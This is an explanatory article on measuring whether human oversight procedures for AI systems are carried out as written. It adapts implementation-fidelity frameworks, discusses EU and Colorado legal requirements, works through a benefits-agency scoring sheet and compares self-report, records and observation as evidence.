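# Measuring Whether AI Oversight Procedures Are Carried Out as Written

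## What implementation fidelity means and how it applies to AI oversight

Many laws and company policies require a person to check what an AI system produces, but an organization can easily have such a rule without anyone following it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts without proper notice or adequate human review, as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported. European law limits when software alone can make decisions this serious. Uber is appealing, and according to Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, it says that people take part in these decisions today. A policy document could not show whether they do, so somebody would have to look at what happens when an account comes up for deactivation.

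Implementation fidelity is the degree to which people carry out a program or procedure as its designers intended. Evaluators of school, health and social programs measure it to find departures from the plan, a problem they faced long before AI. For example, a teacher may skip half the lessons of a drug prevention course, or a clinic may offer six weeks of a treatment when the manual calls for twelve. In AI oversight, fidelity applies to an oversight procedure, which is a written rule specifying who must check an AI system's output or action, when, how, and with what power to change it. The person assigned to do this check is the reviewer.

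Fidelity is narrower than effectiveness. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. A reviewer can follow every step of a badly designed procedure without having such an impact.

### The main kinds of oversight procedure

The most familiar kind of oversight is review before a decision takes effect. A radiologist reads an AI-generated report on a scan and corrects it before anyone treats the patient, or a caseworker confirms a proposed refusal of benefits before the letter goes out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common label "in the loop" for a person who approves each decision. Because the output is held for the reviewer, the check either happens or doesn't happen at a definite point.

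Approval of an AI agent's actions works similarly, but the faster pace makes it harder. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, such as running code, sending messages or changing files, and the procedure requires it to pause for permission before some of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write, defend and attack software, would keep an action out of the approval queue if there is less time available than a competent reviewer needs.

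Under monitoring with power to stop ("on the loop"), the system acts without waiting for a person, who watches and steps in when something looks wrong. Most of the time, a person doing this job properly takes no visible action. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), researchers in computer science, psychology and law, point out in their human oversight framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching.

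Review after a complaint starts only when the person affected objects. Uber says its drivers have this option too. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging such a procedure by the number of complaints, since people may not know it exists or may fear that using it will count against them. It also calls for proof that someone other than the original decision-maker re-examines the case.

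All four kinds deal with individual cases. Gaube and colleagues add two surrounding layers: systemic oversight, in which developers monitor overall performance and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Measuring whether reviewers follow their procedure fits best under compliance oversight.

### The elements of fidelity

Research on fidelity developed around prevention and treatment programs, where it was also called "program integrity". The University of North Carolina (UNC) traces the standard list of five dimensions to a 1998 review by Dane and Schneider. Adherence is whether staff deliver the program as written. Exposure, or dose, is how much of the program participants receive. Quality of delivery is how staff deliver it, and participant responsiveness is how far participants engage with it. Program differentiation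 means identifying which features distinguish the program from others and which of those features are essential.

Later reviewers accepted the list but disagreed about how to use it. Some thought any one of the five elements was enough to measure fidelity, while others wanted all five. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) instead gave the elements different roles.

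In this framework, fidelity is measured as adherence, which includes exposure. Adherence has four parts: content (the active ingredients of the program), coverage (how many of the people who should get the program do get it), frequency and duration. For each part, evaluators can compare what was done with what was written. In a thirteen-session parent training program, trained coders scored videotapes to see whether the educators had delivered the prescribed content. At a residential program for adolescents with substance abuse problems, staff spent only about half of the required time on the prescribed activities, according to their logged hours.

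Four other elements raise or lower adherence: complexity, support, quality of delivery and responsiveness. Complexity includes how vaguely the designers described the program. In a study of clinical guidelines, general practitioners reported following clear and detailed recommendations almost twice as often as vague ones. Support, which Carroll and colleagues call facilitation, covers manuals, training and feedback. Responsiveness covers the staff as well as the participants, because teachers who dislike a program tend to deliver less of it. The evidence for this part of the framework is uneven. Carroll and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how much support changes fidelity, and they presented the whole framework as still to be tested.

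Essential components, which belong to neither group, are the steps a program needs to have its intended effect. An evaluator can identify them by asking the designers or, better, by comparing outcomes across versions of the program with and without particular steps. Once the essential components are known, staff can adapt the rest to local conditions. Until then, Carroll and colleagues require fidelity to the whole program.

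*Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* (Hasson, 2010) added two more influences, context (the organizational, economic and political surroundings) and recruitment (how people come into the program and why some stay out). Both schemes are still in use. The process evaluation in *A rehabilitation intervention to improve recovery after delirium in older people* uses Carroll's framework with Hasson's additions. *Bridging evidence and practice*, on a blood pressure program in a US health center, uses the older five dimensions.

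### The elements translated

For an AI oversight procedure, the elements turn into questions like these:

| Element | Role | Question about the oversight procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Measured | Does the reviewer take each prescribed step, such as opening the source file or recording a reason? |
| Coverage | Measured | What share of the cases that need review does a reviewer check? |
| Frequency | Measured | Do checks happen as often as the rule says? |
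| Duration | Measured | Does each check, and the checking as a whole, last as long as the rule says? |
| Complexity | Influence | How many steps and exceptions are there, and how exactly does the rule state them? |
| Support | Influence | Do reviewers have training, usable tools and feedback? |
| Quality of delivery | Influence | How well does the reviewer examine the output? |
| Responsiveness | Influence | Do reviewers think the check worth doing? Do affected people know about it? |
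| Context | Influence | Do workloads, targets or managers push reviewers toward quick approval? |
| Recruitment | Influence | How does a case reach a reviewer, and which cases never do? |
| Essential components | Identified separately | Which steps must happen if the check is to stop a wrong output? |

In AI oversight, the closest counterpart to recruitment is the selection of outputs for review, usually by a confidence threshold or a routing rule. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

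Some written procedures already cover several of the questions. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is the protocol for a trial in which an AI system answers questions from patients who have had a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. Trained researchers read every interaction log daily, looking for inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe answers. Each week two clinical experts independently score a random 20 percent of the answers for accuracy, completeness, safety and clarity, and a third, senior clinician settles their disagreements. The protocol specifies the content, coverage and frequency of these checks, so an outsider could compare each with the records.

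Quality of delivery does not fit neatly in the table. Carroll and colleagues treat it mainly as an influence on adherence, which suits a parenting course, where a badly taught session may be only partly delivered. In AI oversight, however, a reviewer can complete every required step and still produce a worthless review. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI systems that draft doctors' notes, describes clinicians who must spot omissions and shifts of emphasis that are hard to see in the text. A doctor could open, read and sign every note, score perfectly on adherence, and miss most of these problems. Carroll and colleagues allow evaluators to treat quality as a separate aspect of fidelity where a clear benchmark for it exists. At least in principle, oversight can be judged by whether the reviewer stops wrong outputs and lets acceptable ones through,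 so it makes sense to measure quality separately from adherence.

### Who delivers oversight, and to whom

A teacher delivers a school program, and the pupil receives it. In AI oversight, the reviewer delivers the procedure, and the person the decision affects, such as a driver, patient or benefits claimant, receives it. The AI system supplies the material under review and has neither role.

The parallel is useful but imperfect. A pupil sits in the lesson and can be bored by it, whereas a claimant usually never learns that a caseworker looked at the file. Responsiveness therefore has to be measured mostly in the reviewer. The blood pressure study provides a precedent, since it measured responsiveness as the satisfaction of the clinic staff. Review after a complaint is the exception, because it starts only when the affected person acts. When a reviewer approves an agent's change to a company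 database, it may be hard to identify any particular recipient.

A second difference is that few oversight procedures have been tested in trials. Many health and education programs have been, so evaluators know roughly what full delivery should achieve. With oversight procedures, evaluators largely have to guess which components are essential. The conditions for effective review in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* are reasonable guesses. They include a reviewer who could do the task unaided, enough time, the relevant evidence at the point of decision, and a judgment that the reviewer writes down before seeing the machine's recommendation. Under Carroll's rule, an organization that cannot yet tell which steps are essential should require its reviewers to follow all of them.

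The AI system can also change while the oversight procedure stays the same. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* (Nilsen, Hald and Neher, 2026) compares AI in healthcare with the established practices that implementation research usually studies. Locked tools, whose internals stay fixed after launch, fit the existing frameworks fairly well. Systems that adapt or generate open-ended text are harder to fit, because updates and shifts in the incoming data change what staff are working with. The paper is about the tools themselves, but the same difficulty applies to procedures for overseeing them. Two years after launch, reviewers may still follow a procedure as written even though it no longer covers the errors the system makes.

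### The Type III error

A Type III error means blaming a program's design for a failure that happened because people did not carry it out. Hasson gives the classic example, Dobson and Cook's 1980 study of a program for ex-offenders. Only one in twenty participants had received the program as the study described it, so the outcome data could not show whether that program worked.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI oversight. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 refusals of benefits, 80 of them wrong, and the rule says that a caseworker must review each one. In practice, the caseworkers open only 100 files, chosen at random, which contain about 8 of the wrong refusals. Even if they catch all 8, the other 72 go out. A manager who compares 80 errors with 72 will conclude that human review hardly helps, and may drop it. But the caseworkers caught every error in the files they opened, and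 the remaining errors were in the 900 files that nobody reviewed. If they had caught none, 80 errors would have gone out, so reviewing 100 files could reduce the count by only about 8, however good the caseworkers were.

Low fidelity can still result from a flawed design. The caseworkers may have opened only 100 files because they had no time for more, in which case the procedure was at fault for requiring ten times the labor the office had. Carroll and colleagues allow for something similar when they note that the essential components may be the hardest to implement. Gaube and colleagues go further and accept that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. A low fidelity measurement shows that the procedure was not carried out as written. Finding out why requires examining the influences in the table, starting with complexity, support and context.

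### Process evaluation of AI so far

Process evaluation is the study of what happened during a program's delivery, as opposed to what resulted from it. Evaluators have begun to apply it to AI, mostly with AI tools as the program. *Bringing implementation science to AI*, from the development research organization IDinsight, responds to an evaluation framework for AI in international development that tests the model, the product, the user's behavior and the final impact. IDinsight argues that these levels miss the delivery system around the tool. For example, a midwife may use a risk-prediction app flawlessly, but her patients will be no safer if the referral hospital has no room for them. IDinsight wants a process evaluation, with fidelity among its measures, to come before any impact trial, partly so that nobody makes the Type III error of misreading failed implementation as "AI not working".

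*Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* (Severinsen, Silsand and colleagues, 2026) is a large process evaluation that followed a Norwegian hospital trust from 2020 to 2024 as it bought and introduced software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. It drew on 65 interviews, observation and documents. It found that clinicians' trust depended on extensive local validation, and that radiographers joined the project late although their work changed a great deal. The software is not allowed to make decisions by itself, so the arrangement always included a human check. But the evaluation was about the tool's introduction and did not set out to score how faithfully staff followed a review rule. Only five hours of its observation were spent watching radiographers use the software.

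Research on oversight itself has produced parts of what a fidelity study would need. Gaube and colleagues supply a template for writing down who monitors, on what signals, how often, and with what authority to intervene. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. The template records the intended process, which any fidelity measurement needs as its starting point. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives an observable indicator for each of its conditions, such as the proportion of decisions with a judgment recorded before the machine's verdict. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or openly declare as an assumption.

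There is less evidence about practice. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 US federal AI requirements. The true share may be higher, since some agencies may have met the other requirements without publishing evidence of it. The figure also concerns agencies' duties more than the conduct of individual reviewers. Published fidelity scores for AI oversight procedures in use are still hard to find, although evaluators have long produced such scores for parenting courses and drug treatment.

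## Turning a written rule into steps that can be checked

Many oversight rules are too vague to score. If a rule requires "meaningful human review" of an AI system's recommendations, two inspectors could watch a caseworker handle the same claim and disagree about whether a meaningful review took place, because the rule doesn't define one. Before measuring fidelity, an evaluator has to break the rule into separate steps and define what counts as completing each one. The result is a fidelity instrument, usually a checklist or scoring sheet that someone fills in for each case.

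### Building a fidelity instrument

The evaluator first lists the procedure's components, which are all the things that the written procedure, the training material and the software manual require somebody to do. Each entry should have one actor and one action. "The caseworker reviews the file and records a decision" becomes two entries, because a caseworker can easily record a decision without reviewing the file. If the documents leave out who acts or when, the evaluator asks the people who wrote the procedure and adds their answer to the instrument. The list is useful beyond scoring, since Carroll and colleagues report that programs whose designers identified all the key components in advance achieved higher adherence than loosely structured ones.

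The evaluator then marks the essential steps. Researchers have tested so few oversight procedures in trials that, for now, the evaluator has to choose these steps by argument. One way is to imagine a reviewer who skips one step and performs all the others perfectly. If that reviewer could no longer stop a wrong output, the step is essential. Opening the evidence is essential by this test, but filing a monthly summary probably isn't. The marks are provisional, so reviewers still have to follow the unmarked steps.

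For each component, the evaluator next defines what counts as done, partly done and not done. A second person should be able to check each definition against something concrete, such as a timestamp, a completed field or a document that the reviewer opened. "Considered the evidence carefully" can't be checked this way. "Partly done" needs the most careful definition, because scorers tend to put every awkward case there unless the definition names a particular shortfall, such as a written reason that cites a regulation but no fact about the person. Some steps, such as a manager approving a payment before it goes out, can only be scored as done or not done.

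Last, the evaluator defines which cases each step applies to. This can change the result more than anything else in the instrument. Suppose a rule sends disagreements between the reviewer and the AI system to a supervisor. In 200 reviewed cases, the reviewer disagreed 20 times, and the supervisor received 15 of those disagreements. Adherence to that step is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. An evaluator who divides by all 200 cases gets 7.5 percent, and one who counts the 180 agreements as successes gets 97.5 percent. A scoring sheet therefore needs separate codes for a step that did not apply, a step that applied but nobody took, and a case where the evaluator cannot tell. The evaluator should also define the applicable cases before looking at the data, and should not leave that choice to the reviewers, who could improve their scores by deciding that difficult cases did not need review.

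A short trial usually exposes weak definitions. Two people score the same dozen cases separately, and where their scores differ, the wording probably needs revising.

### Clear rules and vague ones

Exact wording may also make people more likely to follow a rule. Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners were almost twice as likely to follow clear guideline recommendations as vague ones. Researchers rated how specific each recommendation was, and the doctors themselves reported whether they had followed it.

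That design makes the size of the effect uncertain. Doctors can report with some confidence whether they followed a clear recommendation, but almost anything could count as "monitor the patient appropriately." The vague recommendations may also have dealt with harder or more disputed questions, which doctors would have handled in different ways however well the guideline was written. So an agency that rewrites a vague oversight rule should not expect adherence to double. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, since it fits the results for well-planned programs.

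Making a rule more precise can also make it harder to follow, because each clarification may add a step or an exception. Carroll and colleagues found that people deliver simple programs more faithfully than complex ones, and they conclude that programs that are both simple and specific have the best prospects. This suggests writing an oversight procedure as a few exact steps rather than forty. Even an exact procedure may not be worth following, a concern that Ben Green's study of 41 oversight policies raises.

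### What European law requires

An evaluator in the European Union can start from the EU AI Act, passed in 2024. It places duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job interview or a public benefit.

Article 14 of the Act is mainly about design. The provider, the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests. These are all abilities, so a provider could supply them to an office whose staff never use them.

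Only one part of Article 14 comes close to being a step an evaluator could score. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. An evaluator can look for confirmations from two different people, both timestamped before the action.

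Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system runs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, where it controls them. Those logs help an evaluator, but they may record only what the software did, not what the reviewer looked at.

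The Act originally set these duties to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization can also stay outside Article 22 by having someone take part in the decision, but guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require more than a token gesture. That participant must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider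 all the relevant data.

Courts have applied this test. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank employee's signature at the end therefore does not by itself make the decision a human one. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favor of several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, because the company had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. The fine Uber received in August 2026 also concerns deactivations, and the company's appeal may give judges another chance to specify what the staff would have had to do.

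### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's new rules contain a more detailed list of evidence than either European law. They implement Senate Bill 26-189, a state law on automated decision-making. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the governor signed the law in May 2026 and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the law covers decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education, health care, insurance and public benefits. It applies only if a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking the person.

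The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the central provision. If a system produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organization making the decision reviews it before or during that process, Colorado presumes that the output materially influenced the result. The organization can rebut the presumption, but it has to bring evidence. Relevant evidence includes showing that the person who decided

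- independently reviewed or analyzed substantial information other than the output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to conduct that review, and
- had the expertise that the subject required.

A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the review of work samples. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

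In August, an earlier draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), proposed two versions of the test. The stricter version treated an output as trivial only if its effect on the decision was trifling or incidental. To rebut the presumption, an organization could show, among other things, that the decision maker had recorded an independent judgment before the output became available. The more lenient version disregarded any output that was not a substantial factor, and it relied on independent analysis, authority and understanding of the subject. The adopted evidence, as Staney quotes it, looks closest to the lenient version's list, with time added. It is harder to measure, because two timestamps can establish whether a judgment came before a score, but an evaluator needs to know much more to decide whether somebody analyzed "substantial information".

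The presumption helps determine whether the law's other duties apply, but does not itself require an independent review. An organization that cannot rebut it must, within 30 days, send a rejected person a disclosure explaining the tool's role. If the person then asks for a human review, the organization must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI. The statute grants this review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The law firm Seyfarth described the August draft's version as a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. Colorado's law therefore involves two separate checks, one made while a decision is being reached and another that a person can request after being rejected.

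Organizations have a reason to design their records now, but a regulator is unlikely to ask to see them soon. Staney described the rules on December 3 as adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organizations have 60 days to correct a violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law, which was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated April 27, bars the attorney general from enforcing that law or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and from opening an investigation. The order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make.

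### Objections to the Colorado rules

Business groups objected mainly to how many decisions the rules would cover. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued in July that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's, which covers only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business avoids that category in California if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's criteria are similar, but Colorado presumes that an output mattered once someone has seen it, so even an employer with conscientious reviewers needs to keep proof. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the more lenient of the two August versions.

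SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, made a narrower argument that firms' use of automation to sort out which accounts or applications a person should look at should not count as influencing the person's decision. The Colorado General Assembly already excluded from the statute administrative routing that does not materially influence who gets an opportunity or service, along with tools that only organize or present information without producing a score or similar inference. Excluding more would be risky, because sorting determines which cases a reviewer never sees. If software refuses some claims outright and sends only the doubtful ones to a caseworker, even a perfect review of the doubtful ones will not help the people whose claims the software refused.

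The other complaints were about time and cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that companies needed at least twelve months after the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this statement was not binding and that the office had published no estimate of compliance costs. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported similar concerns from technology and banking groups at the public hearing on October 26. The court order from April already temporarily shields companies from enforcement, though nobody knows for how long.

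Consumer groups, by contrast, asked for stronger rules. The privacy organization EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in the request, and EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing.

### What can be observed and what must be inferred

Together, these laws require fairly few things. An evaluator can observe some of them directly. For others, the best available evidence is a trace that usually accompanies them.

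| Requirement | Source | What an evaluator can observe | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of other information | GDPR guidelines, Colorado, California | Which documents the reviewer opened, and when | Whether the reviewer read and weighed them |
| Independence from the output | Colorado | Whether the reviewer saved a view before the score appeared | Whether that view came from the evidence or from a guess at the score |
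| Enough time | Colorado | Caseload and staff hours | How much time a proper review needs |
| Authority to disagree | AI Act, GDPR guidelines, Colorado, California | Written powers, a working "reject" function, past rejections that stood | Whether reviewers feel free to use it |
| Competence or expertise | AI Act, GDPR guidelines, Colorado | Qualifications and training records | Whether these are enough for the case at hand |
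| Awareness of automation bias | AI Act | Attendance at training | Whether the reviewer resists the machine's suggestion |
| Two separate checks of a biometric match | AI Act | Two entries by different people | Whether the second person looked or simply agreed |
| Deadlines | Colorado | Dates of requests and replies | Very little |

An evaluator usually has to infer whether the requirements that matter most for catching errors were met. Deadlines are the easiest to observe, but an office could meet them all with reviews that changed nothing. That is a reason to write procedures so that important mental steps leave a written record. For example, an agency can require caseworkers to write down their independent opinion before seeing the score.

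### A worked example: the benefits agency

Consider a benefits agency that uses an AI system to screen claims. The system gives each claim a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be ineligible, and it flags claims above a set score for refusal. The agency's old policy was that "a caseworker reviews all AI-recommended refusals". The new procedure has five steps. For every flagged claim, the caseworker must

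1. open the file,
2. record a view before seeing the score,
3. compare the two, with power to reject the score,
4. write a reason specific to the case, and
5. send any disagreement to a supervisor within two working days.

The procedure applies to every claim that the system flags, including those no caseworker handled, unless the claimant withdraws the claim before a decision. If a refusal letter goes out without a review, that claim stays in the count and fails the first four steps. An evaluator who compiled the list from completed reviews would miss these claims.

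| Step | Applies to | Done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the file | All flagged claims | The caseworker opens the claim form and every supporting document before recording a view | The caseworker opens only some of them in time | The caseworker opens none of them in time |
| 2. Record a view | All flagged claims | The caseworker saves "pay" or "refuse", with a ground, before the score appears | The caseworker saves a view in time but gives no ground | There is no view, or the caseworker saves it after the score appears |
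| 3. Compare | All flagged claims | The caseworker marks whether the recommendation matches the earlier view, then enters a final decision that needs nobody's approval | The caseworker enters a final decision but does not mark the comparison | There is no earlier view or no final decision, or a manager or the software blocks a rejection |
| 4. Give a reason | All flagged claims | The reason names a fact from this file and the eligibility rule it bears on | The reason names only the fact or only the rule | The field is blank, or holds a stock phrase or a reference to the score |
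| 5. Refer disagreements | Flagged claims where the earlier view or the final decision is "pay" | The supervisor receives the case within two working days of the final decision | The supervisor receives it on working days three to ten | The supervisor has not received it after ten working days |

If a caseworker records no view before opening the score, step 1 instead requires them to have opened the file before the final decision. A claim passes a step only if the step is fully done. The "partly done" column is there to help managers find the cause of a problem.

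Steps 1 and 3 are essential, as argued earlier, because a caseworker who never opens the file has only the score to go on, and one who cannot reject the score cannot stop a wrong refusal. Step 2 is probably important because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, but a careful caseworker might still catch errors if this step is skipped. Steps 4 and 5 mainly help other people check the work and learn from it. The agency requires all five steps until it has evidence about which ones matter.

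Step 3 depends partly on how the office is run. In this agency, a rejection takes effect as soon as the caseworker enters it, and the supervisor looks at it afterward. If a supervisor had to approve each rejection first, the caseworker could only suggest it. The evaluator should test the "reject" function and read the written delegation of powers once, before scoring individual claims.

A useful test for step 4 is whether the sentence would still make sense in another claimant's file. "Does not meet the criteria" would fit any file, while "The March payslip shows earnings above the monthly limit" fits only one and points to a rule. In August, the Colorado Department of Law made a similar distinction in its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which cover the explanations that organizations send to people they reject. The draft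 treated a reference to "internal standards or policies" as insufficient, but accepted a reason based on an applicant's credit score and length of employment.

Step 5 applies even when the caseworker drops an earlier view to follow the AI system's score. Suppose a caseworker opens the form and both payslips in a file, saves the view "pay, earnings below the limit", and then sees a score of 91. The caseworker marks a mismatch, changes the decision to "refuse", gives "high risk of ineligibility" as the reason, and sends nothing to the supervisor. The agency's ordinary statistics would show a completed review in which the human agreed with the AI system. On the scoring sheet, the claim passes steps 1, 2 and 3 but fails step 4, because the reason only repeats the score, and step 5, because the earlier view was "pay". If the caseworker had skipped step 2 and refused the claim, the evaluator could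 not tell whether the caseworker had disagreed with the score and would have to code step 5 as "cannot tell". A claim that fails step 2 because the caseworker skipped it also automatically fails step 3, so the agency should not treat those two failures as separate problems.

No scoring sheet will fix one weakness in the procedure. Caseworkers receive only flagged claims, so they know before opening a file that the system's result points toward refusal, even though the score is hidden. The agency could weaken that hint by mixing some unflagged claims into the queue, but this would add work.

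Even perfect scores would not satisfy every legal test. The five steps produce evidence of independent review and of authority, but not of whether caseworkers had enough time or expertise. To rebut Colorado's presumption, an organization with this procedure would also want its staffing and training records.

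## What self-reports, records and direct observation each reveal

The scores on the benefits agency's scoring sheet will depend on where the person filling it in gets the information. *A general framework for fidelity assessment* sorts the sources into self-reports, records and direct observation. These can conflict on the same claim. For example, a caseworker may sincerely report having read a claimant's file, while the software logged the file as open for four minutes and a colleague saw the caseworker spend those minutes on the phone.

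### Asking, reading records and watching

Self-report is the easiest method to use. Staff score their own work on a survey, rating scale or checklist. *Using Treatment Integrity in the Classroom to Bring Research and Practice Together*, a guide for special education teachers by De Fazio, Fain and Duchaine, points out that this takes no second person, but advises against using it alone because teachers' scores can be too high. However, only self-report can show whether the caseworker found the payslips convincing.

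A self-report can be inflated without being dishonest. Drake (2013) compared teachers' own reports on a health education program with scores from classroom observers and from coders who listened to audiotapes. Drake thought many of the differences arose because the three groups interpreted the same events differently, and that teachers may also have felt pressure to say they had done what was expected.

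School researchers use the term "permanent products" for the records and other physical traces that work leaves behind. If a behavior plan requires adults to award a pupil points at set times, the completed point sheets are evidence of whether they recorded the points on schedule. Collecting the sheets takes little extra work. This method can't check steps that leave no trace, such as praising a child, and a teacher who forgot the points all day could fill in the sheet at the end of the day.

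In AI oversight, the permanent products are forms, sign-offs, written reasons and software logs. When a caseworker ticks "file reviewed", the tick is a record, but its content is a self-report and can be wrong for the same reasons as any other self-report. A log entry showing that a document opened at 10:42 is a by-product of the work, so creating it didn't depend on anyone's memory or judgment.

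In direct observation, a trained person watches the work, or a recording of it, and scores each step. Education researchers generally treat it as the standard for judging the other methods. But *Examining the Correspondence Between Teacher- and Observer-Report Treatment Integrity Measures* (McLeod, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) lists several drawbacks. Direct observation is expensive, staff may find it intrusive, and most observations last only 30 to 60 minutes, so observers miss things people rarely do. That last problem is serious for AI oversight, because a caseworker may reject the system's recommendation only once a week.

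Organizations often check whether a procedure was followed by asking the people who carry it out. Dorsey and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research* (2018), analyzed a year of recorded meetings between 28 supervisors and 98 clinicians in children's mental health services in Washington State. The supervisors checked whether clinicians were following the treatment in 64 percent of the meetings. They looked at progress notes in 6 percent and at the clinician's actual practice in 5 percent. In at least 53 percent of the meetings, then, they checked without looking at either, presumably relying on what the clinician told them.

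### How accurate teachers' reports are

Much of the evidence on how these methods compare comes from schools. De Fazio and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Wickstrom and others as evidence that self-report can overstate fidelity. Fallon, Sanetti and colleagues write in *Direct Training to Increase Agreement Between Teachers’ and Observers’ Treatment Integrity Ratings* that teachers commonly overestimate their own fidelity.

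McLeod and colleagues tried to build a self-report measure without the usual faults. They wrote 24 items to match an existing observation scale, tested the wording in interviews with eight teachers, and trained the teachers who would use it. Fifty-four preschool teachers then completed the form weekly, 618 times in all, about their work with 91 children at risk of emotional and behavioral disorders. The teachers still reported doing more than observers saw. Exaggeration may not explain the whole gap, since a weekly report covers hours when no observer is present. But the teachers' scores also did not track the observers' scores for the same practices. A manager therefore could not have corrected the self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount, or relied on them to show which teachers were doing more.

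Gresham, Dart and Collins (2017), in *Generalizability of Multiple Measures of Treatment Integrity*, asked how many measurements it takes to get a dependable estimate. Six teachers at three sites ran the Good Behavior Game, in which teams of pupils earn rewards for following class rules. Direct observation gave the most dependable scores, followed by permanent products and then self-report. Four observations, made at a rate of two a week, were enough to reach a dependability coefficient of 0.821.

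The coefficient, written φ, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between teachers. In its simplest form,

φ = T / (T + E/n)

where T is the variance between teachers, E is the error variance of a single observation (a good day, an odd lesson, a lenient observer) and n is the number of observations. If φ is 0.821 when n is 4, E must be about 0.87 times T. By the same formula, a single visit would give a φ of only 0.53, two visits 0.70 and eight visits 0.90. These extra figures assume that errors on different visits are independent, and an estimate from six teachers is rough to begin with. Still, they suggest that an evaluator who watches each caseworker once will learn a good deal about that particular morning and much less about the caseworker. Four one-hour visits to each of 30 caseworkers would take 120 hours, before anyone wrote up a score.

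Other studies found teachers' reports to be accurate. *Evaluating the Implementation Quality of a Social and Emotional Learning Program* (Dowling and Barry, 2020) examined MindOut, a twelve-session course for Irish pupils aged 15 to 18. After each session, teachers filled in an online form that asked, among other things, whether they had delivered each of the two to four key activities. Pairs of researchers visited six randomly chosen schools and scored the sessions independently before agreeing on a final score. In all six schools, the teacher's adherence score for the observed session was within 10 percent of the researchers' score. The teachers and researchers probably agreed on nearly everything, because with so few activities per session, disagreeing about even one would normally produce a larger gap.

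These teachers were also willing to admit omissions, reporting that they delivered 71 percent of the key activities on average across the course. But they presumably knew that researchers were in the room for the sessions in the comparison, so a false report would have been pointless. Dowling and Barry had to leave out a seventeenth school because its teacher completed fewer than half of the weekly forms. Missing reports are a general weakness of self-reporting, since someone who neglects the program may neglect the paperwork too.

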